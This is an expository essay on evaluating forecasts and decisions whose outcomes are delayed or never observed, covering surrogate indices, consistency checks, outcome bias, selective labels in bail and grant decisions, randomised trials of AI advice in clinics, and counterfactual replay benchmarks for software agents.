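- Unconfoundedness: after allowing for X, nothing that affects the results also influenced who got the treatment. Random assignment guarantees this.
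- Surrogacy: Prentice's condition holds.
- Comparability: the same early measurements and background go with the same distribution of outcomes in the past data as in the new experiment.

The two data sets can't confirm surrogacy or comparability, because neither records both the treatment and the final outcome.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, whose participants other researchers had followed for nine years. At the Riverside site, the programme raised the average employment rate over those 36 quarters by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first six quarters, using three other sites for the past data, gives an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gives 11.7 points. An index built from the first quarter alone gives 1.1. Without the full nine years of records, nobody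 could have known that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several earlier studies.

Early citations could serve as a surrogate for the later influence of a research paper. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two models, A or B, is better at picking papers that will prove influential. Historically, 60% of papers with high early citations have proved influential, and 10% of the rest. A year after the models choose, 50% of A's papers have high early citations, and 30% of B's. The index for each model is

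A: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

B: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

so A looks better. But A may be picking fashionable papers, which gather citations quickly and then fade. If only 30% of its highly cited papers prove influential, its true rate is

A: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20

and B was the better picker all along. The ranking reverses as soon as the rate for A's highly cited papers drops below 40%. Surrogacy fails here because, among highly cited papers, it still matters which model picked them. Nothing in the first year's data would warn the evaluator, since A's citation counts are the same in both cases.

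If early citations had become less informative for both models, with 30% in place of 60%, A would score 0.20 and B 0.16. Both original estimates would be too high, but A would still be ahead. An evaluator who needs only a ranking should therefore worry most about anything that makes one model's highly cited papers differ from the other's.

A hidden common cause can also mislead a picker who relies on early citations. A famous laboratory's papers tend to attract early citations, and its resources may help its ideas last. If she picks papers that are highly cited for some other reason, she won't get the same long-term benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this kind of confounding leads to overestimates of the long-term effect, even if the treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate.

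TastyBench, a benchmark of research taste, uses early citations without an index. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models through reinforcement learning (training by reward) by how fast they gathered citations in their first 15 months. A model reads short descriptions of the papers' core ideas and chooses between papers in pairs. These choices are turned into a ranking, and the model's score is the correlation between that ranking and the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly with each of three prompts. Summaries of 300 to 400 words didn't help much. When Gemini could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, its score rose to 0.525.

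These models are no longer the strongest, and a low score was hard to interpret even at the time. The models may have lacked taste, or the short descriptions may have left out what made a paper useful. Citation speed over 15 months may also have little to do with a paper's worth. The designers chose this measure because it favours methods other researchers can quickly put to use, but they didn't compare it with later influence. They also had no human scores for comparison, so nobody knows whether an experienced researcher would have done better.

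### A surrogate that failed

The classic failure comes from heart medicine. People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would save lives by comparing the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment.

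After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on the drugs encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo, according to the medical digest Journal Watch (1991). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the risk of death from an irregular heartbeat as 3.6 times higher on the drugs. The investigators stopped that part of the trial early.

The drugs had improved the surrogate but made the outcome worse. Extra beats did predict death in untreated patients, but the drugs must also have affected survival in some other way, which the investigators couldn't identify. No amount of data on untreated patients would have revealed this. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later also made a comparability error, by applying the trial's result to heart patients quite unlike those in it.

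CAST doesn't show how often surrogates fail. Online companies have more experience with surrogates than most, since the large ones run at least 10,000 experiments a year and rarely have time to observe long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that effects seldom change direction between the short and long run, although they agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

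The exceptions resemble the fashionable papers. Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including a measure against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Participants also worried about gaming. If engagement after seven days has always predicted engagement after 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises seven-day engagement without improving 60-day engagement. A model trained to pick papers with high early citations might similarly weaken the link between citations and influence.

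Platforms can run a few long experiments to check whether a surrogate still predicts the long-term outcome, and workshop participants concluded that there is no substitute for these experiments. Someone evaluating research taste would have to follow a model's picks for ten years to do the equivalent.

### Checking forecasts against each other

An evaluator can find some errors without knowing the outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win without doing so. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to forecast sporting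 records in successive years, some of its forecasts had the records getting worse, which is impossible.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten such rules, including these, where F is the probability that the model gives:

| Check | Rule for consistent forecasts | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 50% that a bill passes and 60% that it doesn't |
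| Consequence, where P implies Q | F(P) ≤ F(Q) | 50% to win a cup and 40% to survive its first round |
| Condition | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 50% for P, 50% for Q given P, and 50% for both |

They measure an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it. For a forecast a that something will happen and a forecast b that it won't, this is

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

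Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.06 because the same error counts for more near certainty.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, as measured by Brier scores on questions that had resolved by August 2024. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9 for some checks, including the one on conditions, but other checks did little to predict accuracy.

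One reason for the difference may be that some checks are easy to pass. A program that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten, including negation and consequence. It fails the condition check because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

The checks can refute a set of forecasts, but passing all ten wouldn't prove much, because a mistaken picture of the world can still be coherent. Someone wrongly convinced that a major war will start next year can work out the consequences for trade, oil prices and elections without a single contradiction.

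Training or correcting a model to be consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to related questions until they fit together. It improved on the checks it was built to satisfy but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy came from models that nobody had tuned for consistency, and it may not hold if developers start competing on consistency scores.

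A system can fail a check and still be useful. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a position with no pawns and no castling available doesn't change who should win, but it changed the engine's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. Such large errors were rare, and someone who judged the engine by them alone would badly underestimate how well it plays.

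### Questions that take twenty years

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so evaluators can use them before anyone knows the answers. Similar checks could be written for questions that resolve in 2046, but they wouldn't measure whether the forecasts are accurate. If an energy company asked a model whether fusion will supply a tenth of the world's electricity by then, consistent answers would show only that the model hadn't contradicted itself.

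A backtest over the same twenty-year span would ask a model to forecast 2026 from 2006. The model would have to be trained only on text from before 2006, and Zhang and Stadie point out that such a model is too outdated to stand in for a current one. Telling a current model to ignore what it has learned since then doesn't reliably work. A surrogate needs past cases that have run for the full twenty years, so its historical rates would have to come from cases that began in 2006 or earlier, and those rates would still have to hold in 2046. Scoring forecasters against one another's answers avoids the wait, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy.

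The company could look at the model's record on short-term questions. If the model can't forecast a month ahead, it probably shouldn't advise on 2046. But a good record over weeks supports a twenty-year forecast only if the skill carries over to longer periods, and testing that directly would take twenty years.

Even then, one result would be weak evidence of the forecast's quality. If the model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been right, since about three in ten such events shouldn't happen. Suppose 70% was the true chance and a second model gave 60%. The second model gets the better Brier score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The first model leads by only 0.01 per question on average, but on any single question it is either ahead by 0.07 or behind by 0.13. It would take about 340 independent questions like this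 one for its expected lead to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

Long-range questions are rarely independent of one another. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues describe a set of questions about American politics in 2025, put to models before the 2024 presidential election. A careful model averages its forecasts over both possible winners. If a reckless model instead treats one candidate's victory as certain and guesses right, it beats the careful model on many of the questions. When an evaluator compares many models, the top scorer may well have made a lucky bet of this kind.

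Their most extreme case is a set of 100 questions, one for each cardinal who might become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration looks poor because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, even though her forecasts are clearly more useful. The evaluator has 100 resolved questions, but they all depend on the same election.

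## How can a decision be scored when the alternative was never tried?

An energy company can score a forecast about fusion by waiting until 2046. It can't score a model's advice to build a fusion plant instead of a wind farm this way, because it will never see what the wind farm would have earned. Researchers in statistics, medicine and law have found methods to recover some of this missing information. Each method requires an assumption about the options nobody tried, and nearly all require many similar decisions.

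### Potential outcomes

Each option has a potential outcome, the result it would produce if someone chose it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out a standard notation for this. Let u be a unit, such as a pupil or a research proposal, let t be a treatment, and let c be the alternative to it. The effect of t on u is

Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

which is the result with the treatment minus the result with the alternative. Nobody can observe both terms for the same unit, and Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A child who spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic programme can't also spend it on the standard one.

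Sometimes we can reasonably assume that the same action would have the same effect if repeated. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off believes she has seen both outcomes, because nothing else in the room seems to have changed. She would be less sure if the light had been flickering all evening. A similar assumption lets an evaluator rerun a software agent from a saved point, or replay a strategy game, to try the alternative.

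Otherwise, researchers have to settle for an average. They give t to some units and c to others, and estimate

T = E[Y(u, t)] − E[Y(u, c)]

where E is the average over the whole population. With 100 pupils in each arithmetic programme, they can estimate how much the new one raises scores on average. They still won't know whether it helped any particular child. Holland adds that both approaches depend on assumptions that are usually impossible to test.

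### Good decisions with bad results

Judging a decision by how it turned out ignores what would have happened under the alternative. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people judge decisions by their outcomes even when they have all the information the decision-maker had. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead with the operation.

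If the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, the man can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with it and 10 without it, so the decision looks sound. Whether he dies during surgery doesn't change that calculation. The students rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and saw one version in which the treatment worked and another in which it failed.

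| Decision | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician orders a test too inaccurate to affect treatment | 1.15 | 1.20 |

Across the seven matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 on average. The true bias may be larger, because many students said they remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the effect again.

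Knowing how the rejected option would have turned out doesn't remove the bias. When Baron and Hershey described gambles for money, people thought better of the gambler's reasoning if the option she had turned down did badly. Those who were asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't affect their judgment, but they still took outcomes into account.

Outcomes can still be legitimate evidence. An evaluator who doesn't know what information a decision-maker had may reasonably suspect that a surprising success came from something the decision-maker knew. Outcomes also help when nobody knows the odds. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition, where each card drawn is evidence about the rest. This works only over a series of similar decisions, so a funder could learn more about a model from sixty grants than from one.

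### Selective labels

A long series of past decisions has a different flaw, which is that outcomes are recorded only for the options someone chose. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls such data selective labels and gives the example of bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, partly by predicting whether the defendant will come back to court. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that prediction was right.

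Testing a bail algorithm on released defendants means testing it on people whom judges already considered safe enough to release. Its accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on everyone else. This problem remains even though the number of cases makes bail look ideal for machine learning. Judges make bail decisions millions of times a year, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018).

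Doctors know a closely related problem as verification bias. A doctor orders the definitive test for a disease mainly when she already suspects it, so the patients whose disease has been confirmed or ruled out are not typical. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns predicting heart disease from electrocardiograms, traces the idea to 1983. It also cites later work in which scoring a model only on patients with recorded outcomes substantially distorted the estimate of how well it would do in practice.

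More records may not help, because the people who made the decisions may have seen things that nobody wrote down. Two defendants can have identical files, but the judge may release only the one whose employer came to court to vouch for him. If the employer's support also makes him more likely to return for trial, his behavior doesn't reliably show what the jailed defendant would have done. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded differences leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

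### Bounds on the missing results

Suppose a funder received 100 research proposals ten years ago. Its reviewers funded 60, and 45 of those (75%) succeeded by a standard everyone accepts. An evaluator now asks a model with no information about the results to choose 60 of the same 100 proposals. The model picks 50 that the reviewers funded and ten that nobody ever funded.

| Who chose the proposal | Proposals | Successes |
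|---|---|---|
| Reviewers and model | 50 | 40 |
| Reviewers only | 10 | 5 |
| Model only | 10 | Unknown |
| Neither | 30 | Unknown |

If all ten of the model's extra picks would have failed, its success rate would be 40/60, or 67%. If all ten would have succeeded, it would be 50/60, or 83%. The reviewers' 75% falls between the two, so the records can't show which picker is better.

Of the model's picks, 50 have known results, and 40 of those succeeded. This 80% success rate doesn't show that the model chose better than the reviewers, because they chose the same 50 proposals. The comparison depends on the ten proposals that only the model chose and the ten that only the reviewers chose. Five of the reviewers' ten succeeded, so the model did better if at least six of its ten would have succeeded, and worse if fewer than five would have.

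These bounds require no assumption about why the reviewers turned the ten proposals down. The gap between them is the share of the model's picks that nobody tried, here ten out of 60, or about 17 percentage points. The gap can be much wider when a funder can afford only ten of 100 proposals. If the model also picked ten, and agreed with her on four of which three succeeded, its success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

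An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming more. The reviewers presumably had some reason to reject the ten proposals, so perhaps those would have succeeded no more often than the funded ones did. This assumption caps their success rate at 75% and lowers the model's upper bound from 83% to 79%, which still doesn't settle the matter. She could settle it by assuming that fewer than half of them would have succeeded, but then the assumption would determine the answer.

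### Weighting by the chance of selection

To get a single estimate in place of a range, the evaluator can let each funded proposal stand in for similar ones that the reviewers turned down. Let Yᵢ be 1 if proposal i succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let e(xᵢ) be the chance that reviewers would fund a proposal with its recorded features xᵢ, and let n be the number of proposals the model picks. The estimated success rate of those picks is

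V = (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ / e(xᵢ)

where the sum includes only the picks that reviewers funded. A success that had a one-in-two chance of funding counts twice, and one that had a one-in-four chance counts four times.

Suppose 40 of the model's 60 picks came from established laboratories. The reviewers funded all 40, and 35 succeeded. The other 20 came from newcomers, and the reviewers funded ten of them, of which five succeeded. The estimate is then

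V = (1/60) × (35/1 + 5/0.5) = 45/60 = 75%

so the model does exactly as well as the reviewers. The 80% figure was too high because it gave too little weight to newcomers, who succeeded less often.

This estimate is right only if the newcomers who were rejected would have done as well as those who were funded. If the reviewers interviewed all the newcomers and funded the most impressive ones, it is probably too high. If only three of the ten rejected newcomers would have succeeded, the model's true rate would be 43/60, or 72%, and the reviewers would have picked better than the model, but the records would look the same. For this reason, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only bounds when the decision-maker may have seen more than the records contain. To get an exact answer, it assumes that the recorded features account for everything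 relevant about who was selected.

Weighting also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of proposal the model would fund must have had a real chance of being funded by the reviewers. If they never fund applicants without a doctorate, no funded proposal can stand in for one from such an applicant. When the chance is small, one lucky project could decide the result, because a success that had a 2% chance of funding counts as 50 successes. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), selectively labelled data rarely have overlap, because the cases people find easiest to rule out never get a recorded outcome. These data can't show whether a model can recognise good proposals that every reviewer rejects, though that ability would be extremely valuable.

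### Lenient panels and lotteries

Some decision-makers approve more than others, and an evaluator can use that difference to score a model. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their version of this method contraction. Suppose the funder divides 200 proposals at random between two panels. The strict panel funds 60 of its 100, and 45 succeed. The lenient panel funds 80 of its 100, and the model removes the 20 it rates lowest from those 80. The remaining 60 were all funded, so their outcomes are on record. If 48 of them succeeded, the model's success rate is 80%, compared with the strict panel's 75%.

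The random division matters because it gives both panels a similar mix of proposals. The panels must also affect the projects only by choosing them. If the lenient panel also gave its researchers bigger grants, the evaluator would wrongly credit the model with the effect of the extra money. The outcomes of the 20 proposals that the lenient panel rejected remain unknown, so the evaluator has scored the model only when it works after a lenient human screen, and it may perform differently alone.

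With 60 grants on each side, a five-point lead could also easily be luck. The difference would reach two standard errors only with about 560 grants on each side. Courts have far more cases than most funders have grants. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) lists several bail studies, including the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, that compare judges who release different shares of defendants.

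A funder could also create overlap with a lottery. It might fund the 50 proposals that reviewers rank highest, reject the bottom 30, and draw lots for ten grants among the 20 in between. Each of those 20 would have exactly a 50% chance, and no private impression of the applicant could affect who wins. The lottery would meet both conditions for weighting, at least for proposals near the funding line. Reviewers' low agreement with one another suggests that they can't reliably rank borderline proposals, so the funder would probably lose little by choosing among them at random.

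Proposals far below the line still get no money. Suppose six of the model's ten unusual picks fall in the lottery band and four fall below it. The lottery winners' results give an estimate for the six, with a good deal of chance error, but the unknown outcomes of the other four still leave a gap of about seven percentage points in the model's success rate. To close it, the funder would have to give grants to a few proposals that its reviewers considered hopeless.

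### Randomised trials of AI advice

Many organisations won't let a model make important decisions alone, but they may let it advise the people who make them. An evaluator can then show the advice in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a framework for using this kind of experiment to compare decisions made by a human alone, a human with AI advice, and an AI alone.

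In their bail example, a judge can make two kinds of mistake. One is to release someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The other is to demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Only the first kind is visible, because nobody observes what a person who had to post cash bail would have done without that condition. The framework measures the total harm as

R = (share of mistaken releases) + ℓ × (share of unnecessary bail demands)

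where ℓ is how bad an unnecessary bail demand is compared with a mistaken release.

Randomisation makes it possible to compare unnecessary bail demands without counting them. Suppose that in each group of 100 cases, g people would behave well if released. Nobody knows g, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Without advice, the judge releases 55 of these people, so there are g − 55 unnecessary bail demands. With advice she releases 60, which leaves g − 60. The advice has prevented five unnecessary bail demands, whatever g is. In general,

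R(with advice) − R(without advice) = (change in mistaken releases) − ℓ × (change in successful releases)

and both changes are in the records. If the advice also causes two more mistaken releases per 100 cases, the difference is 2 − 5ℓ per 100. The advice then helps if ℓ is above 0.4 and does harm if ℓ is below it, so the evaluator still has to choose a value for ℓ. A funder could use the same design by showing reviewers a model's opinion on a random half of the proposals.

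The defendant mustn't know whether the judge saw the advice, since that could affect his behavior. The advice in one case also mustn't influence the judge's decision in another. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this second condition more plausible, but a judge who sees hundreds of recommendations may start to make the decisions the algorithm would recommend even when it is switched off. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about designing trials for people in that position.

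No group in the trial has an AI deciding alone, so the framework can give only bounds on how well that would work. The missing outcomes are those of people whom the AI would release but the judge did not, and the bounds are narrow if there are few such people. But researchers can run any model on the old cases, so a single trial can be used to test models that didn't exist when it took place.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had. But seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's rate of mistakes. Following the formula alone would have led to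 unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. When the researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-weight language model, its decisions were also harsher than the judge's and more often mistaken.

These were interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and much stronger models now exist. The framework also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended if released without it, even if that person would have paid the bail and offended anyway. More data wouldn't fix this limitation. Accounting for it means considering what the same person would do both with and without cash bail, which requires stronger assumptions.

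### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Medicine now has larger trials that measure the results of advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one from 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use an adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 51 to use the same record system without it. The adviser read the officer's notes during the consultation and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with its suggestions, which the officer could ignore.

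The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned them after three days and again after 14, without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms or the officer had missed a diagnosis. Two physicians reviewed each possible failure.

| Outcome within 14 days | With AI advice | Without AI advice |
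|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospitalisation | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment may have reversed the direction of the effect because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics; one clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. The effect could be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

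Expert ratings were more favourable. Physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the AI, while the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who used the adviser.

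So the decisions looked better, but the patients didn't clearly benefit. The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit, because the researchers had planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Officers also didn't always take the advice. In 1,000 cases with a red signal, they followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians were also judging from the notes, which the AI may have improved more than the care. A trial that measured deaths and hospitalisations would avoid that problem, but these are so rare in primary care that it might need more than 100,000 patients.

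*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing two options for the same patient. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers wrote a care plan and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians who had examined and treated the same patients assessed the plans without knowing which had involved the AI, and laboratory tests provided ground truth for some common conditions. Researchers using this design can see both decisions for each patient but only one outcome, because each patient receives only one course of treatment.

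A trial can also show that advice changes decisions without showing whether it improves them. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital, where researchers randomly gave patients access to a chatbot before they saw the doctor. The chatbot tended to steer patients away from medication and towards diagnostic tests, and the doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. Without data on health outcomes, we can't tell whether that shift helped or harmed patients.

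At least one such trial has tested AI business advice, though with a model that is now long out of date. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave randomly chosen Kenyan business owners an assistant based on GPT-4. They found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who had been struggling did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while the more successful ones may have gained over 15%. The two groups got similar advice but acted on different parts of it, so the result depends on the owners' judgment as well as the model's. Cirera (2026), in *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, registered a newer trial that gives firms AI tools and text messages about industry benchmarks and registering the business. If every treated firm gets both, the trial won't separate the effect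 of the tools from that of the messages.

### Decisions that happen once

All these methods learn about one decision from others like it. Suppose a company's board asks a model whether to merge with its largest rival. There is no group of similar boards to randomise, and no lenient board that approved mergers a stricter one would have rejected. Bounds can still be calculated, but with one decision and one untried option, they range from certain failure to certain success. The board can look at other companies' mergers, but it has to assume that its own would turn out like theirs, and its members may disagree about exactly that. An early surrogate, such as the share price after six months, would show only how the chosen option was going.

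The board could instead ask whether the advice was sound given what anyone knew at the time. Baron and Hershey could do this because they told their students the odds of surviving the operation. Nobody has such odds for the merger, so an evaluator would have to rely on experts' opinions of the model's reasoning.

Having many similar decisions isn't always enough either, because one choice can change the results of others. Suppose ten of a city's 1,000 market traders get AI advice to sell phone chargers in a trial, and their profits rise by a fifth. If all 1,000 then get the same advice, the price of chargers will collapse. The trial correctly measured the effect of advising a few traders, but not the effect of advising everyone, which the city needed to know.

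Grant decisions affect one another in similar ways. Ten more projects in one field may hire the specialists that other projects needed. If the funder starts using the model every year, applicants will learn what it rates highly and write their proposals accordingly, so its record on the original 100 proposals may no longer apply.

Researchers can capture some of these effects by randomising whole cities or whole fields of research. But each city counts as roughly one unit, however many traders it has, so a convincing trial needs many cities. A central bank that asks a model where to set interest rates can't randomise by city, because the whole country gets the same rate.

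## When can the untried alternative simply be run?

Unlike a central bank, a software agent (an AI system that works by reading and editing files and running commands) can often face the same decision twice, because everything it acts on may be on one computer. An evaluator can record both potential outcomes by copying the computer's state at the moment of decision, letting the agent take one option, then restoring the copy and making the agent take the other. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026, Taste-Bench and TasteVal, similarly compare attempts at the same task. They score a model's choices by their results, whereas *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores them by agreement with experienced researchers.

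### Restoring a saved state

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses saved states to train agents that fix software bugs. After an agent finishes a task, a program goes back to up to four of its decisions. At each one, it makes the agent do something different and then continue to the end. If the original attempt passes the hidden tests (a score of 1) and the alternative fails them (0), the decision earns a credit of 1 − 0 = 1. In one case, the agent opened a test file on its third turn, saw which numerical tolerance mattered, and fixed the bug. In the replay, it opened the documentation instead and failed.

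Let Q(s, a) be the chance that the agent succeeds after taking action a in state s. The value of choosing a over b is then

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

and each replay gives one noisy sample of it. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, show that the average over many replays recovers the true value. They also point out that this value depends on which alternative the agent is offered and on who finishes the job. Rewriting a large module may be the right choice for an agent that can manage it and the wrong one for an agent that can't.

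Restoring the state exactly takes some work because some tests pass or fail at random, some depend on websites that change, and some depend on which of two processes finishes first. Li and colleagues ran a known correct solution to each task three times and kept the task only if the test results were identical. This removed 6.8% of one pool of tasks and 9.4% of another. Replays also took up 133 of the 321 GPU-hours in each training run. With equal time on the same hardware, the method still produced an agent that solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified (500 real bug reports with tests), compared with 36.7% for ordinary training. In a smaller experiment, the advantage disappeared when replaying took four times as much GPU time.

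Restoring the state perfectly doesn't guarantee that the agent will act the same way again. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results, replays the run from that point, and attributes every later difference to the missing document. That is only safe if the agent would have repeated its actions had the document stayed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that identical agents often diverge within the first few percent of a run. This happened even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

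### How Taste-Bench finds its questions

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, build Taste-Bench from records of finished runs. They look for decision forks, points at which more than one direction was available and one of them led to a better result. The tested model sees the task, the record up to the fork and two possible directions, and has to pick one without seeing what happened next. The label is

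y = argmax U(Eᵢ), for i = 1, 2

where Eᵢ is the evidence that branch i produced, such as test results, and U turns that evidence into a score. In other words, the correct answer is whichever direction ended better.

In one fork, an agent must repair a language model after somebody damaged its embedding table, the numbers it uses to represent words. The agent has noticed that the numbers are too small. It can try multiplying the whole table by various factors, or it can retrain the table on ordinary text and leave the rest of the model alone. The damaged model's loss (its prediction error) was about 10.5. Retraining lowered the loss to 7.38, while the best rescaling lowered it only to 10.15, so retraining is the correct answer.

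The engineering records come from 2,677 attempts by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents at 517 programming tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the research records, which cover 1,132 runs by older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 47 AI research tasks.

Pan and colleagues extract two kinds of fork. A parallel fork comes from two attempts at the same task, one of which did better. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that wrote the questions, read both attempts, found where they diverged, and described the two directions in neutral terms. A detour fork comes from a single attempt in which the agent took a poor direction, hit a visible failure, and recovered by another route. The record shown in the question ends just before the agent took the poor direction, and the two options are that direction and the route by which it later recovered.

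GPT-5.6 Sol proposed 4,657 candidate forks and kept 1,809 after its own checks. It had to reject a parallel fork if the gap in results came mostly from a typo, a crash or luck. Four other models then tried to answer each question from the two options alone, without seeing the task. Pan and colleagues dropped any question that all four answered correctly, because its wording had probably revealed the answer, and this left 729. The same four models then read the full record, including the results, and the researchers kept a question only if all four agreed with its label. The final 502 questions consist of 172 parallel forks and 330 detours.

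### What the models scored

Many models favour whichever option comes first, so each question appears twice with the options swapped, and a model scores only if it is right both times. Independent guesses would score 25%. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, averaged over engineering and research. It had also written the questions, which may have helped, though GPT-5.5 was close behind at 59.5%.

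The comparison with 25% makes the models look better than they should. A model that always preferred the simpler-sounding direction would give the same answer in both orders, and it would score about 50% if simplicity were unrelated to success. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the same direction in both orders on 448 questions and was right on 292 of them. Picking one direction at random for each of those questions would give about 224 right answers.

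Pan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate how far past the fork an observer would have to look before the right choice became clear.

| Where the deciding evidence appears | Questions | Mean of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact before the fork | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Hints before the fork | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| The first observation after the fork | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
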